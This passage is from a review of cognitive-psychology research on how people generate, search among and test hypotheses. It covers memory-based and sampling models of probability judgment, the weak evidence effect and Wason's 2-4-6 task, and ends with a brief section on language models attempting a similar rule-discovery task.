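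But people with large working memories also tend to be better at other things, including mathematics, so they may simply know that probabilities should add up to 100%. Sprenger and colleagues therefore occupied people's working memory during the task. If mathematical knowledge explained the earlier results, this distraction should make no difference.

In the first experiment, 167 people imagined waiting on tables at a diner. They watched four customers order over 50 days, each from his own menu of eight dishes. Afterwards they judged how likely each customer was to order each dish while keeping one, four, six or eight letters in mind. The judgments for a menu added up to 262% on average with one letter to remember and 272% with eight. The increase was statistically significant but less than 4% of the total. People with larger working memories gave lower totals however many letters they had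 to remember, although the correlations were weak (between −0.19 and −0.28). The number of letters did not affect how well people ranked the dishes by likelihood.

Trying to remember letters may not be very distracting, so in the second experiment 73 students tapped keys in response to tones while they made their judgments. The tones came in a regular order in the easy condition and a random order in the hard one. The researchers analysed six of the eight dishes on each menu, which accounted for 88% of the orders. The judgments for these dishes added up to 177% in the easy condition and 192% in the hard one. So distraction raised the judged probabilities, as HyGene predicts, but most of the excess was present even in the easy condition. The experiments can't show whether distracted people recalled fewer dishes or recalled them and failed to take them into account.

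In the third experiment, 101 students did the tapping while they learned the orders, then made their judgments undisturbed. Students who had tapped to random tones recalled fewer dishes and gave higher probabilities. The difference in probabilities disappeared once the analysis took into account how many dishes each student recalled. This suggests that people can misjudge a question because they paid too little attention when they learned the relevant information weeks or years earlier, even if they give the question their full attention now. The evidence that poorer recall raised the probabilities is weaker than the evidence that distraction did, because the experimenters controlled the distraction but not how much each student recalled.

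HyGene had predicted the opposite of this last result. In the simulations, better learning brought more alternatives to mind but strengthened the hypothesis under judgment even more, so its probability went up, whereas the students' probabilities went down. Sprenger and colleagues report that correcting this within the model has proved difficult. Mehlhorn also found discrepancies when comparing people's behaviour with a different model based purely on memory. The evidence supports HyGene's general claim that people judge a hypothesis against the few alternatives they recall, but not its account of how strongly they weigh each one.

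### When the first idea is a good one

It is often sensible to think of the most common causes first, as a doctor does when she considers a cold before a rare infection. Weber and colleagues (1993), in *Determinants of Diagnostic Hypothesis Generation*, tested whether physicians do this. They wrote case histories that fitted two types of diagnosis, one more common but less serious than the other, and varied how many symptoms and background facts pointed to each. Physicians produced a diagnosis earlier and more often when more of the evidence pointed to it and when the disease was more common. They showed little sign of base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is. HyGene's explanation would be that common diseases leave more past cases in memory.

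Physicians were also more likely to think of a diagnosis if they had recently seen a similar case. Whether this helps depends on the disease. A patient with influenza in the morning is a reason to suspect influenza in the afternoon, because the virus may be going around. But after seeing a brain tumour, a doctor will recall that diagnosis more easily even though the next patient with a headache is no more likely to have one, so availability is misleading. Availability also misleads when a doctor's past patients differ from her current ones, for example after she moves from a hospital ward to general practice.

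People who recall the most common hypotheses first can still miss the right one if they recall only a few. Someone who thinks of the three most popular dishes covers 86% of the orders in the unbalanced pattern but only 54% in the balanced one. In the balanced pattern she will miss the right dish almost half the time, even though she has made no mistake about frequency. This may be why the curriculum advisers did so poorly, since a student's courses are often compatible with many different majors.

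A serious disease may also deserve attention even if it is improbable. The less common diagnosis in the physicians' case histories was the more dangerous one. Doctors who list diseases strictly by frequency are right about which is most likely, but they may need to rule out the dangerous one first, which they can do only if it is on their list.

### Ideas that come to mind for other reasons

Whether a possibility comes to mind depends on both how likely and how good people think it is, according to *What Comes to Mind?* (Bear, Bensinger and colleagues, 2018). When asked for the first thing that occurs to them, people tend to give answers between what they consider average and what they consider ideal. Someone who believes that the average person watches three hours of television a day, and that one hour would be ideal, might first think of two.

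Kominsky, Knobe and Bonawitz, in *Children use positive prescriptive information when asked to predict random samples*, looked at whether people can put these values aside. They told children and adults that a fictional tool's length affected how well it worked, then asked about both the first example that came to mind and an example picked at random. The children leaned towards the best tool in both cases, but the adults ignored quality when asked about a random pick. In a second experiment, the children showed this bias when they had learned which tools were good but not when they had learned only which were bad. The journal version, *The Development of the “First Thing That Comes to Mind”*, reports on 397 children aged four to nine and 189 adults.

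People who want an explanation often start with whatever comes to mind. A manager wondering why sales have dropped may think of a seasonal dip before a bad product, partly because she would prefer that explanation. However, the participants had to name a typical or random example, not explain anything, and the adults' answers suggest that the wording of the question can remove the effect. Asking "what usually causes this?" may therefore produce less wishful answers than "what do you think happened?", though the tool experiments did not test that.

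People can also overlook a whole class of possibilities. In *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, Adams, Converse and colleagues (2021) found that people trying to improve objects, ideas and situations tend to look for something to add, even when taking something away would work better. According to The Week's *Why people systematically discard subtractive solutions* (2021), the researchers considered two explanations. People might think of both kinds of change but reject the subtractive ones more often (a matter of evaluation), or they might never think of the subtractive ones (a failure of generation). The researchers concentrated on the second explanation.

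Across their eight experiments, participants were less likely to find a better subtractive solution if the task didn't prompt them to consider subtraction, if they had only one chance to notice that adding worked badly, or if they had to do something else at the same time. The prompt may have reminded people of an option they had overlooked, or it may have told them that removing things was allowed. The second explanation can't account for the effects of extra chances and distraction, which gave people no new information about the rules. Distraction may have limited how far people searched, as it did in the diner experiments. According to *Why our brains miss opportunities to improve through subtraction*, a summary from the Batten School at the researchers' university, additive ideas come quickly and easily, while subtractive ones take more effort. People who accept the first workable idea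 will therefore usually add something.

The bias probably does not hold for every kind of problem. *Adding is favoured over subtracting in problem solving* (2021), a commentary published with the study in *Nature*, points out that people imagining how events could have turned out differently are more likely to undo something they did than to add something they failed to do. If people look for explanations in the same way, they may blame a failure on an action someone took before they think of a precaution nobody took.

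## How people search outward from a starting hypothesis

People often think of explanations that they don't remember from past cases. A patient may have two diseases in a combination her doctor has never seen or read about. Even eight diseases, each present or absent, give 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and no doctor can match every one to a past case. In the model by Dasgupta and colleagues, a person reaches such hypotheses by starting from one she already has and moving step by step to others.

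The model is meant to explain why people reason well in some experiments and badly in others. When researchers supply the hypotheses, people often judge them nearly as Bayes' rule prescribes, for instance when they predict how long everyday events will last. Supplying the hypotheses helps less with unnatural problems, such as conscious reasoning about randomness or rare events. People make systematic errors when they have to come up with the hypotheses themselves. In the model, both results come from the same search, which can cover a short list thoroughly but only a small part of a large set.

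### Moving from one hypothesis to the next

Statisticians call this kind of search Markov chain Monte Carlo, and they use it to estimate probabilities that are too hard to calculate directly. The model's rule for switching hypotheses fits into one formula. If a person holds the hypothesis h and thinks of another, h′, she moves to it with this probability:

min[1, P(d | h′) P(h′) / (P(d | h) P(h))]

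If she stays at h, she counts it again. When she stops, her probability for each hypothesis is the share of steps she spent on it. She compares only two hypotheses at a time, so she never has to compute the sum over all 256 that Bayes' rule requires. After a great many steps her answers match Bayes' rule, but after a few they still depend on where she started.

Dasgupta and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures for four respiratory and four gastrointestinal diseases. Suppose that a patient has a fever, nausea and fatigue. Their figures give these values for three of the 256 combinations:

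| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food poisoning alone | 0.099 | 0.059 | 0.0059 |
| A cold alone | 0.099 | 0.010 | 0.0010 |
| Stomach cancer alone | 0.021 | 0.000065 | 0.0000014 |

If a doctor has food poisoning in mind and then thinks of a cold, she switches to the cold with a probability of 0.0010 / 0.0059, or 0.17. Even if a cold occurs to her five times in a row, there is a 39% chance that she sticks with food poisoning each time.

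If she has stomach cancer in mind instead, a cold is more than 700 times as probable, so she switches to it as soon as she thinks of it. A poor starting hypothesis can therefore lead her to a different category of disease.

In the model, hypotheses that resemble the current one also come up more often, so a doctor thinking of one gastrointestinal disease will probably think of another next. Dasgupta and colleagues use this to explain anchoring, the influence of an initial value on a later estimate. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people saw a roulette wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then guessed what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. Those who saw 10 gave lower guesses. According to the model, people start from the number they saw and move away from it in small steps, but stop too soon.

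### How the wording of a question sets the starting point

In the model, the search starts from any hypotheses the question names. If the question names none, the search starts from a hypothesis drawn at random according to the priors, which is usually a common one. Two questions with the same correct answer can therefore lead to different judgments.

The table shows the calculated average judgment of many doctors who consider the three hypotheses above. Each doctor judges the probability that the patient's disease is gastrointestinal, and the exact answer is 85%. The starting hypothesis counts as her first step, and each of the other two is equally likely to occur to her next. If the question names no disease, she starts from food poisoning or stomach cancer, with probabilities proportional to their priors.

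| Wording of the question | After 4 steps | After 20 steps | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Food poisoning or any other gastrointestinal disease" | 91% | 87% | 85% |
| "A gastrointestinal disease" | 89% | 86% | 85% |
| "Stomach cancer or any other gastrointestinal disease" | 75% | 83% | 85% |

A doctor who starts from food poisoning tends to stay on that hypothesis, and each step she stays adds to the total for gastrointestinal disease. A doctor who starts from stomach cancer leaves it at once, and half the time she moves to a cold, which doesn't add to that total. Naming a likely disease therefore raises the judged probability of gastrointestinal disease above what people give when no disease is named (subadditivity), and naming an unlikely one lowers it (superadditivity). Both effects fade as the search gets longer.

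Dasgupta and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated all 256 combinations. The likely examples were food poisoning and stomach flu, and the unlikely ones were gastroenteritis and stomach cancer.

### Guessing the hidden objects

To test these predictions on people without medical training, Dasgupta and colleagues used ordinary scenes. They took the real frequencies of objects from a database of scenes that people had labelled by hand. In their first experiment, 59 participants imagined a friend looking at a scene that the participants couldn't see. The friend named one object, such as a pillow, and the participants had 20 seconds to judge, from 0 to 100, how likely the scene was to contain another object from some category.

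The category might be objects beginning with A. Some questions named only the category. Others listed typical members (an armchair, an alarm clock, an apple) or atypical ones (an arch, an airplane, artichokes), followed by "any other object starting with an A", so all three versions covered the same objects. Each participant answered nine questions, three of each kind. Compared with questions that gave no examples, judgments were higher with typical examples and lower with atypical ones (p < .01 for both).

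The model came close to these averages when the researchers set it to 230 steps and assumed six hidden objects. Many of these steps return to the same hypothesis, so the model considers fewer than 230 different ones. The researchers gave every hypothesis an equal chance of coming up next, instead of favouring similar ones, so their experiments test the starting point and the rule for moving, but not whether people search among neighbouring hypotheses.

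In the second experiment, 180 people saw the same examples with different objects. "Bed skirt, bedspread" is typical of a scene with a pillow and atypical of a scene with a faucet, while "bucket, bread" is the reverse. Atypical lists again lowered the judgments, and which lists did so depended on the object the friend had named. The effect thus comes from how well the examples fit the evidence, not from the particular words. But typical lists did not raise the judgments this time.

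If people stop sooner when they are hurried or distracted, both effects should grow. In the third experiment, both effects appeared again in 62 people who had five seconds per question and earned more for answering faster. Subadditivity was larger among faster answers than slower ones (p < .05), while superadditivity was about the same (p = .4).

In the fourth experiment, 69 people had to remember three digits while making their judgments. Superadditivity was stronger than in the first experiment, but subadditivity was not. So distraction increased superadditivity and speed increased subadditivity, although according to the paper's general discussion, both increased superadditivity. Neither comparison used random assignment, because participants chose how fast to answer, and the first and fourth experiments involved different groups of people.

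Dasgupta and colleagues also report that the model needed fewer steps to match people under pressure, 170 in the third experiment and 110 in the fourth. They adjusted the number of hidden objects too, from six to three and then to two. Each of these experiments supplied only three averages, and a model with two adjustable numbers can easily come close to that many. The fit to the first two experiments is better evidence, since the same two numbers had to match nine averages.

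### Earlier evidence that examples can lower a judgment

Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, had already found that naming atypical members of a category lowers its judged probability. For example, people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". Support theory cannot explain this, because it assumes that naming members never reduces a category's support. Naming typical members had no effect, which is also a problem for the sampling model.

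Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that the earlier participants searched for longer because they had no deadline, and that subadditivity wears off sooner than superadditivity in a long search. This could be right, but they also found no subadditivity in their second experiment, which kept the 20-second limit.

In an earlier study of 162 students in Britain and the United States, mentioning an atypical example of a hypothesis lowered its judged probability (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001, *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*). One question described Sarah, an energetic eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely it was that she "hates some types of pets", as opposed to loving all of them. For others, the question included a typical example ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") or an atypical one ("horses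 or some other types of pets"). Over seven questions like this, the average judgments were 56.2 with no example, 57.3 with a typical one and 44.6 with an atypical one.

Other students spent a minute memorising a list of words that included the tarantulas or the horses, then answered the question without an example. Their averages were 55.1 and 55.0. Having horses in mind made a difference only when the question mentioned them. That result fits the sampling model if only the question sets the starting point. It fits less well with the model's explanation of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number on a wheel can also set the starting point.

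Sloman and colleagues explain superadditivity by how people interpret the category. A person who hears "a disease" thinks of typical diseases, and any examples the question names partly replace these. This implies that naming an atypical example will raise the category's judged probability if the evidence for that example is strong, and they found that it does. The sampling model can also account for this result, because its predictions depend on how probable the starting hypothesis is, not on how typical it is. The explanations differ on whether the effect should shrink as people think for longer. The sampling model predicts that it should, but a person who has interpreted the question in an unusual way has no obvious reason to change her interpretation.

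Longer descriptions may also seem less likely because they are harder to take in. In the six studies in Redden and Frederick's *Unpacking Unpacking* (2011), adding detail often lowered the judged likelihood of an event, especially when people already had those details readily in mind. This effect may contribute to superadditivity, but it cannot fully explain the hidden-object results, because the typical and atypical lists were about equally long and changed the judgments in opposite directions.

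### When supporting evidence lowers belief

Brown University (2011) describes experiments by its psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman in which evidence for an unlikely cause lowered people's judgments, as an unlikely example can. People estimated how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Those who first read that the Senate had passed a bill offering a $250 tax credit for such cars gave lower estimates than those who had not. But other people, shown only the sentence about the tax credit, rated it as evidence in favour.

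The psychologists call this the weak evidence effect, and they found it in people's bets too. *The "Weak Evidence Effect"* (Scharfenberg, 2011) describes an experiment with 98 Americans about a month before the 2010 congressional elections. Some read that a Republican candidate in a close race had won a newspaper's endorsement. Participants could choose between $10 for certain and $30 if the Republicans won the House. Those who read about the endorsement were less willing to bet on a Republican victory.

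Fernbach and colleagues argue that people concentrate on the cause they are given and neglect others. On this account, without the sentence about the tax credit, people would have thought of better reasons to buy an electric car, such as the price of fuel. In the sampling model, the search starts from the weak cause. Dasgupta and colleagues simulated a doctor who learns that the patient's grandmother had stomach cancer, and raised the prior for that disease from 0.05 to 0.06. This should raise the probability of a gastrointestinal disease very slightly. In the simulation the probability fell, because the search started from stomach cancer, which is still more than 3,500 times less probable than food poisoning.

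However, people may have a better reason to lower their estimates. If someone trying to persuade them offers a weak argument, she probably has no stronger one. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) tested this with a game in which a contestant sees five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long. She shows one to a judge and wins if he decides that the average length is above five inches. If she shows a six-inch stick picked at random, the other four should average about five inches, which makes the overall average about 5.2. But if six inches is her longest stick, the other four should average about 3.5 inches, which makes the overall average about 4.

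Of the 723 participants, 67% expected contestants to show their strongest evidence first. After seeing weak evidence, their belief in the contestant's case fell to 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral, while the other participants' belief stayed at 50.1. Nobody in this game had a neglected cause to think of, so weak supporting evidence can lower belief even without a failure to consider alternatives. Barnett and colleagues note that their explanation can coexist with a narrow search. Fernbach and colleagues designed their second experiment to rule out the inference that no stronger evidence exists, and still found that weak supporting evidence lowered belief, according to the abstract reproduced in the online discussion *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*.

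The sampling model has a further difficulty. In the electric-car question, people reason from a cause to a future effect, while the doctor in the simulation reasons from symptoms back to their cause. The abstract of *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* reports that people overlooked other causes when reasoning forwards but not backwards, based on one study of medical professionals and two of undergraduates. The simulation therefore produces the weak evidence effect in the kind of problem where people seem least prone to overlooking other causes, which is what Fernbach and colleagues attribute the effect to.

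### Searching compared with remembering

HyGene explains subadditivity by people's failure to retrieve some members of a category from memory. It cannot explain superadditivity, because naming a disease in the question can only strengthen its category. Dasgupta and colleagues say their sampling model can explain it because the quality of the current hypothesis affects how open the model is to new ones, a link that HyGene lacks. The same link lets their model reproduce people's lower confidence in hypotheses they thought of themselves, and their higher confidence in a hypothesis when a question lists implausible alternatives.

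The sampling model can also explain a finding by Vul and Pashler, who asked people to guess the same quantity more than once. Averaging one person's guesses reduced the error, but averaging guesses from different people reduced it more. If a person's second search starts where the first one ended, the two guesses will share some of their error.

*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) argues that subadditivity by itself is weak evidence for either model, since simple mistakes in recall can produce it. Suppose a person misremembers one case in ten, counting 10% of the cases of a disease as something else and 10% of the other cases as that disease. Her estimate for an outcome with a true probability of 25% would be 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 75%, or 30%. Her estimates for four such outcomes would add up to 120%, but her estimates for two outcomes of 50% each would still add up to 100%, in line with the Toronto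 students' 99% for survival and death.

Memory errors, though, could produce the Tel Aviv physicians' total of 164% only if the physicians misremembered about a third of all cases, which seems too many for experts. Dasgupta and colleagues add that such errors cannot make people judge a category less probable when a question names some of its members.

The main advantage of the sampling model is that people can reach combinations they have never met. A doctor who has food poisoning in mind may consider whether the patient also has a cold. Before taking the symptoms into account, having both diseases is a quarter as probable as having food poisoning alone, but the three symptoms are about 3.2 times as probable if the patient has both. The rule therefore gives her a 0.80 chance of accepting the combination, even if she has never seen a patient with both. In experiments by Goodman and colleagues,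 people learning to classify objects also combined simpler rules into ones they had not met before.

But every combination in the example is drawn from the same eight diseases, so a doctor who has never heard of a ninth cannot reach it, however many steps she takes. The model assumes that she knows the possible diseases and, at least roughly, how to compare their probabilities. Both must come from memory. The starting point would have to come from memory too for the model to explain why physicians think more readily of a disease they have recently seen.

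*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) addresses an earlier step, how people decide what to consider. It proposes that people build a small model of each new situation from whatever background knowledge seems relevant, then reason within it. A computer program does this by using a language model to write the variables and probabilities that describe the situation. In three experiments, the program's average judgments agreed with people's about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other half. The spread of its answers was also about as close to people's as people's were to each other's. This supports the idea that people construct their hypothesis set on the spot. But the comparison covers only final judgments, so it doesn't show whether people moved through the set in steps or which hypotheses they missed.

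Researchers also disagree about which search procedure people use. *Mental Sampling in Multimodal Representations* (2017) points out that ideas in memory form clusters with wide gaps between them, so a search that moves only to neighbours can get stuck in one cluster. A procedure that runs several searches at once, some of which accept poor hypotheses more readily, matched human behaviour better. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a later model that also covers choices, confidence and response times, still assumes that what comes to mind depends on what came before. To draw hypotheses independently, people would have to know the probability of every hypothesis in advance, in which case they would not need to search.

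Some effects of naming examples may have little to do with search. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai asked some people how likely an Italian businessman was to travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city", and gave others Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki as the examples. Over four experiments with 1,115 people, varied examples led to higher probability judgments than similar ones. This looks like support for the sampling model, because a search that starts from several distant places should reach more of the category.

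But when 494 of the participants listed further examples, those who had seen varied ones did not list reliably more (5.4 against 5.2). Their examples came from slightly more subcategories, but this did not explain the difference in judgments. The effect even appeared in a lottery question where people can hardly have failed to think of the remaining tickets. They thought a person who had bought every ticket numbered above 50 was more likely to win "with ticket number #57, #74, #89 or any other" of her tickets than with 70, 72, 74 or any other.

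### Is a short search rational?

Dasgupta and colleagues argue that stopping early can be sensible because the likely gain from another step of thinking may not be worth the time and effort. They call the resulting biases "computationally rational".

Suppose someone has to choose between two explanations, one with a 70% chance of being right and the other with a 30% chance. Each draw brings one of them to mind at random, with these probabilities, and she picks the one that comes up more often. If she guessed blindly, she would be right half the time. With one draw she is right 58% of the time, with three 61% and with five 63%, and no number of draws can take her above 70%. If the effort of each draw is as bad for her as losing 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, she does best to stop after three.

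The best number of draws depends on the penalty for each one. At two percentage points per draw she should stop after one, and at half a point she should go on to nine. Unless someone measures the penalty separately, a researcher can choose one that makes almost any short search look optimal, and almost any resulting bias look rational. The 230, 170 and 110 steps in the hidden-object experiments came from fitting the model to people's answers, not from estimating the penalty per step. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that they treated time as the only limit, and they leave to future work whether people adjust the length of their search. They also do not claim that every bias results from such a trade-off, since evolution may have given people some fixed shortcuts.

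The theory makes two testable predictions, that people search longer when they are less certain and when more is at stake. Hamrick and colleagues found in 2015 that people generated more hypotheses when they were more uncertain, which supports the first prediction. The hidden-object experiments cannot test the second because they paid bonuses for answering in time, regardless of accuracy. A participant who cared only about money would have answered at once without thinking.

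Even if people search for a rational number of steps, they may not use those steps rationally. Someone who knows that a question has started her off with stomach cancer could ignore her first few steps, or start again from a more common disease. Counting steps also wastes information. In the disease example, a doctor who compares a cold with food poisoning learns that the cold is 0.17 times as probable. If those are the only serious candidates, she can immediately calculate that food poisoning has a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.17), or 85%. The step-counting doctors were still approaching that answer after 20 steps. Counting would be better only if people cannot keep such ratios in mind, and none of the four experiments tested whether they can.

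## Why the search stops too soon

People tend to stop looking for explanations once they have one that seems to work. One reason is that considering an explanation makes it more convincing. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviews evidence that people who have explained how something could be true, or only imagined that it is, become more confident that it is true.

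Koehler argues that when people explain why a hypothesis might be true, they assume for the moment that it is and check how well it accounts for the evidence. Someone who has to explain why the mayor will be re-elected, for example, looks for points in the mayor's favour and may read a dull campaign as the sign of a comfortable lead. The assumption changes how people frame the question, what information they look for and how they interpret it, so the mayor's victory comes to seem more likely and other outcomes less likely. If Koehler is right, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true should have the same effect, even if they don't have to explain it.

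This is consistent with the fishing-lure experiments, in which explaining helped students find the right rule. Those students explained results they had seen and could consider any rule, whereas the person thinking about the mayor is explaining only one outcome, which may never happen.

### Confidence in other people's ideas

Koehler found in 1994 that people were less confident in hypotheses they had thought of themselves than other people were in the same hypotheses, so confidence depends on more than having considered a hypothesis. For example, people who named the film they thought most likely to win the Oscar for Best Picture were less confident in their choice than others who were asked to judge it. On general-knowledge questions, people who came up with their own answers were also less overconfident, and their confidence was a better guide to which answers were right. *Confidence Judgments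 by Actors and Observers* (Koehler and Harvey, 1997) summarises these experiments.

Koehler's explanation is that people who come up with an answer usually think of several first, and still have the rejected ones in mind when they judge the one they chose. People who are given an answer compare it only with a vague "something else". Two further results support this. When both groups knew all the alternatives from the start, the people who had chosen the answers were more confident than the others, not less. This is probably because each had picked the answer that best fitted their own knowledge, while someone else might have preferred a different one. When Koehler gave people an unrelated task between producing an answer and judging it, their confidence rose to about the level of those who had been given the answer.

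Koehler and Harvey repeated the comparison with 60 countries, which people tried to identify from an outline and a few facts such as population and literacy rate. Those who made the guesses were right 32% of the time and gave their guesses an average probability of 38%, while others who judged the same guesses gave them 50%. Unlike in Koehler's earlier results, making all 60 guesses before judging any of them did not raise people's confidence. Koehler and Harvey suggest that the later guesses kept people thinking of other countries, which an unrelated task would not have done.

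They also asked some of those judging other people's guesses to write down one alternative country first. This made no difference to their average, which was 52%. A person who has produced an answer may have rejected several serious candidates, while someone asked for a single alternative may choose a weak one.

The effect depends on the task. It shrank substantially when the answers were years instead of countries. It reversed in a task where people tried to bring a quantity into a target range: those who made the decisions were more confident than those who watched. Years are easy to list, so people judging a date can probably think of the alternatives without having produced the answer themselves. The risk is greatest where the possibilities are hard to list. A manager who receives a report that gives one conclusion and omits the explanations its author rejected may be surer of the conclusion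 than the author was.

### The 2-4-6 task

People also choose tests that are unlikely to expose certain mistakes. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They proposed other sets of three numbers to discover the rule, and he told them whether each set fitted. They announced the rule when they felt sure of it, and could go on testing if they were wrong. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only six people got it right on their first announcement, though 21 eventually did.

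In Wason's task, the rule is any three increasing numbers. Most people start with a narrower guess, such as even numbers increasing by two, and test it with sets like 8-10-12. Wason says yes every time, because any set that fits their guess also fits his rule. People who keep testing this way can never discover that their guess is wrong.

In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) call this the positive test strategy, meaning that people test cases they expect to have the property they are interested in. Others had called it confirmation bias, but Klayman and Ha point out that a positive test can refute a hypothesis. Whether it can depends on how the hypothesis compares with the true rule, as the table shows for someone who believes the rule is "numbers increasing by two".

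| True rule | The hypothesis is | Can a set that fits the hypothesis refute it? | Can a set that breaks the hypothesis refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | too narrow | No | Yes, 2-4-7 gets a yes |
| Consecutive even numbers | too broad | Yes, 1-3-5 gets a no | No |
| Three even numbers | partly right | Yes, 1-3-5 gets a no | Yes, 4-6-2 gets a yes |

Wason chose 2-4-6 because it suggests rules that are too narrow, so people who test only sets that fit their hypothesis don't discover that it is wrong. If their hypothesis were too broad, testing only sets that broke it would mislead them in the same way. People fail at Wason's task because they test in a reasonable way but don't have the broad rule among the hypotheses they consider.

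Even random guesses would do better than a string of positive tests. Three different numbers in random order are in increasing order one time in six, so five random sets have about a 60% chance of including at least one that increases. Unless that set went up in twos, Wason's yes would refute the narrow rule.

### Looking for evidence against a rule

Telling people to look for evidence against their hypothesis did not help them discover the rule more efficiently in two experiments by Tweney, Doherty and colleagues (1980), although they readily adopted the strategy. In one of the experiments, people received the advice only after they had formed a strong hypothesis. Gorman, Stafford and Gorman (1987), in *Disconfirmation and Dual Hypotheses on a More Difficult Version of Wason's 2–4–6 Task*, used an even broader rule, "three different numbers". People told to disconfirm their hypotheses proposed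 more sets that didn't fit them, but did not do significantly better. Only a set with a repeated number breaks this rule, and someone who hasn't thought of repetition has no reason to try one.

Vallee-Tourangeau and New (1998), in *Rational Hypothesis-Testing Strategies in a Rule Discovery Task*, explain why trying to refute a hypothesis is not enough. Someone who believes the rule is even numbers increasing by two could test 6-4-2 or 1-7-23, since both break her rule. The answer to 6-4-2 is no, as she expected, but the answer to 1-7-23 is yes, which refutes her rule. Being told to seek refutation doesn't help her choose between them. To do that, she has to think of other rules that would allow some of the sets she expects to fail.

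Farris and Revlin (1989), in *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, argue that people already do something like this. In their experiments, students who only had to assess hypotheses consistently looked for evidence against them. Students who also had to produce the hypotheses used a different method, which Farris and Revlin call counterfactual. A student who suspects the rule is "even numbers" supposes instead that it is, say, "odd numbers", and tests 3-5-7. If 3-5-7 fits the rule, "even numbers" is wrong. Because 3-5-7 also fits the student's latest hypothesis, an experimenter may mistake the test for confirmation bias, though the student is testing the earlier hypothesis.

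This method works only if people vary the right feature. A student who gets a yes for 3-5-7 can drop "even" but may keep "increasing by two" until she thinks of varying the gaps between the numbers. Farris and Revlin's results suggest that part of the difficulty is coming up with hypotheses. *Effects of Hypothesis Generation on Hypothesis Testing in Rule-Discovery Tasks* also suggests this, as its 108 undergraduates tested hypotheses better when the experimenter supplied them than when the students themselves or other participants had produced them.

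### Two rules instead of one

People did much better when Tweney and colleagues asked them to find two rules. The experimenter called sets that fitted Wason's rule "Dax" and all other sets "Med", and people had to discover the rule for each. Ball and Gale (2006) report in *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 task* that about 20% of people solve the standard task and more than 60% solve the version with two rules.

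Asking people to look for two rules does not make them seek refutation. Klayman and Ha report that people given this task ran positive tests of both rules and used even fewer negative tests than usual. Suppose someone believes that Dax means "increasing by two" and Med means "increasing by some other amount". She tests 2-4-7 because she expects it to be Med, and learns that it is Dax. Tweney and colleagues suggest that such a result, which would otherwise count only as an error, now tells people something about the other rule.

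In another experiment, Tweney and colleagues taught people to work with multiple hypotheses at each step, and this made their performance worse, so having several hypotheses does not help by itself.

Researchers disagree about why two rules help. Ball and Gale's results supported the view that they help because people treat them as complementary, so that whatever is not Dax must be Med. But Vallee-Tourangeau and New describe an earlier experiment in which people were told that a set could be Dax, Med or neither, and the advantage remained. Another explanation is that the second rule draws attention to a useful contrast. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) reports that about 75% of people solved the two-rule version when the experimenter gave 6-4-2 as an example of Med. With 9-8-1 about 34% solved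 it, and with 4-4-4 about 20%, no better than on the standard task. The set 6-4-2 differs from 2-4-6 only in direction, which is the feature that matters to the rule. The set 9-8-1 differs in several ways, and 4-4-4 suggests a contrast between different and equal numbers.

Branchini and colleagues then tested contrasts directly with 180 people, who had three chances to announce the rule. Sixty received no training, 60 learned to list the properties of 2-4-6 and build test sets from them, and 60 learned to do this and also to write down the opposite of each property and build test sets from the opposites. Success rates were 37% without training, 38% with listing alone, and 78% with opposites. The group that used opposites proposed fewer sets before each announcement than the untrained group, but tried a decreasing one sooner. The method may help less with rules that, unlike "increasing", have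 no obvious opposite.

People also explore more widely when they have a use for cases that don't fit the rule. Vallee-Tourangeau and New disguised the task as a search for combinations of three chemicals and gave it to two groups of 31 students. One group learned that the combination 2-4-6 killed plague rats, and had to find the rule for lethal doses. The other learned that it killed the elephant calves it was meant to cure of a parasite, so the useful combinations were those that did not fit the rule. The rule was the same, but eight students found it in the rat version and 16 in the elephant version. The elephant group also tested more combinations before answering (12.3 on average, against 7.5), and 62% of these did not fit the rule, compared with 33% in the rat group. Nobody had told them to question their hypotheses. People may therefore stop early because they already have the result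 they want, and not only because they think they understand it.

Jhaveri and colleagues gave language models from 2024 and 2025 a similar task with various hidden rules, and let each model test up to 45 sets of numbers. In the six set-ups where the model reasoned at length before answering, it found the rule in 42% of games on average. This rose to 55% when the instructions told it to test opposites and to 57% when they asked for two rules. In the five set-ups without such reasoning, the average was 19%, which rose to 25% with testing opposites but fell to 13% with two rules. Models that tried more sets that contradicted their current guess tended to succeed more often, as people did in Wason's experiment. But turning on reasoning in three of the models raised their success without raising the share of such sets they tried, so they must have improved in some other way. The strongest models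 of late 2026 are far more capable and may do much better.

### Familiar solutions and neglected causes

People who have a satisfactory answer may also believe they are still searching for a better one when they are not. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, gave expert chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate, a familiar one and a shorter one that players see less often. Players who had found the familiar checkmate reported that they were looking for something better, but their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered to the solution they already had.

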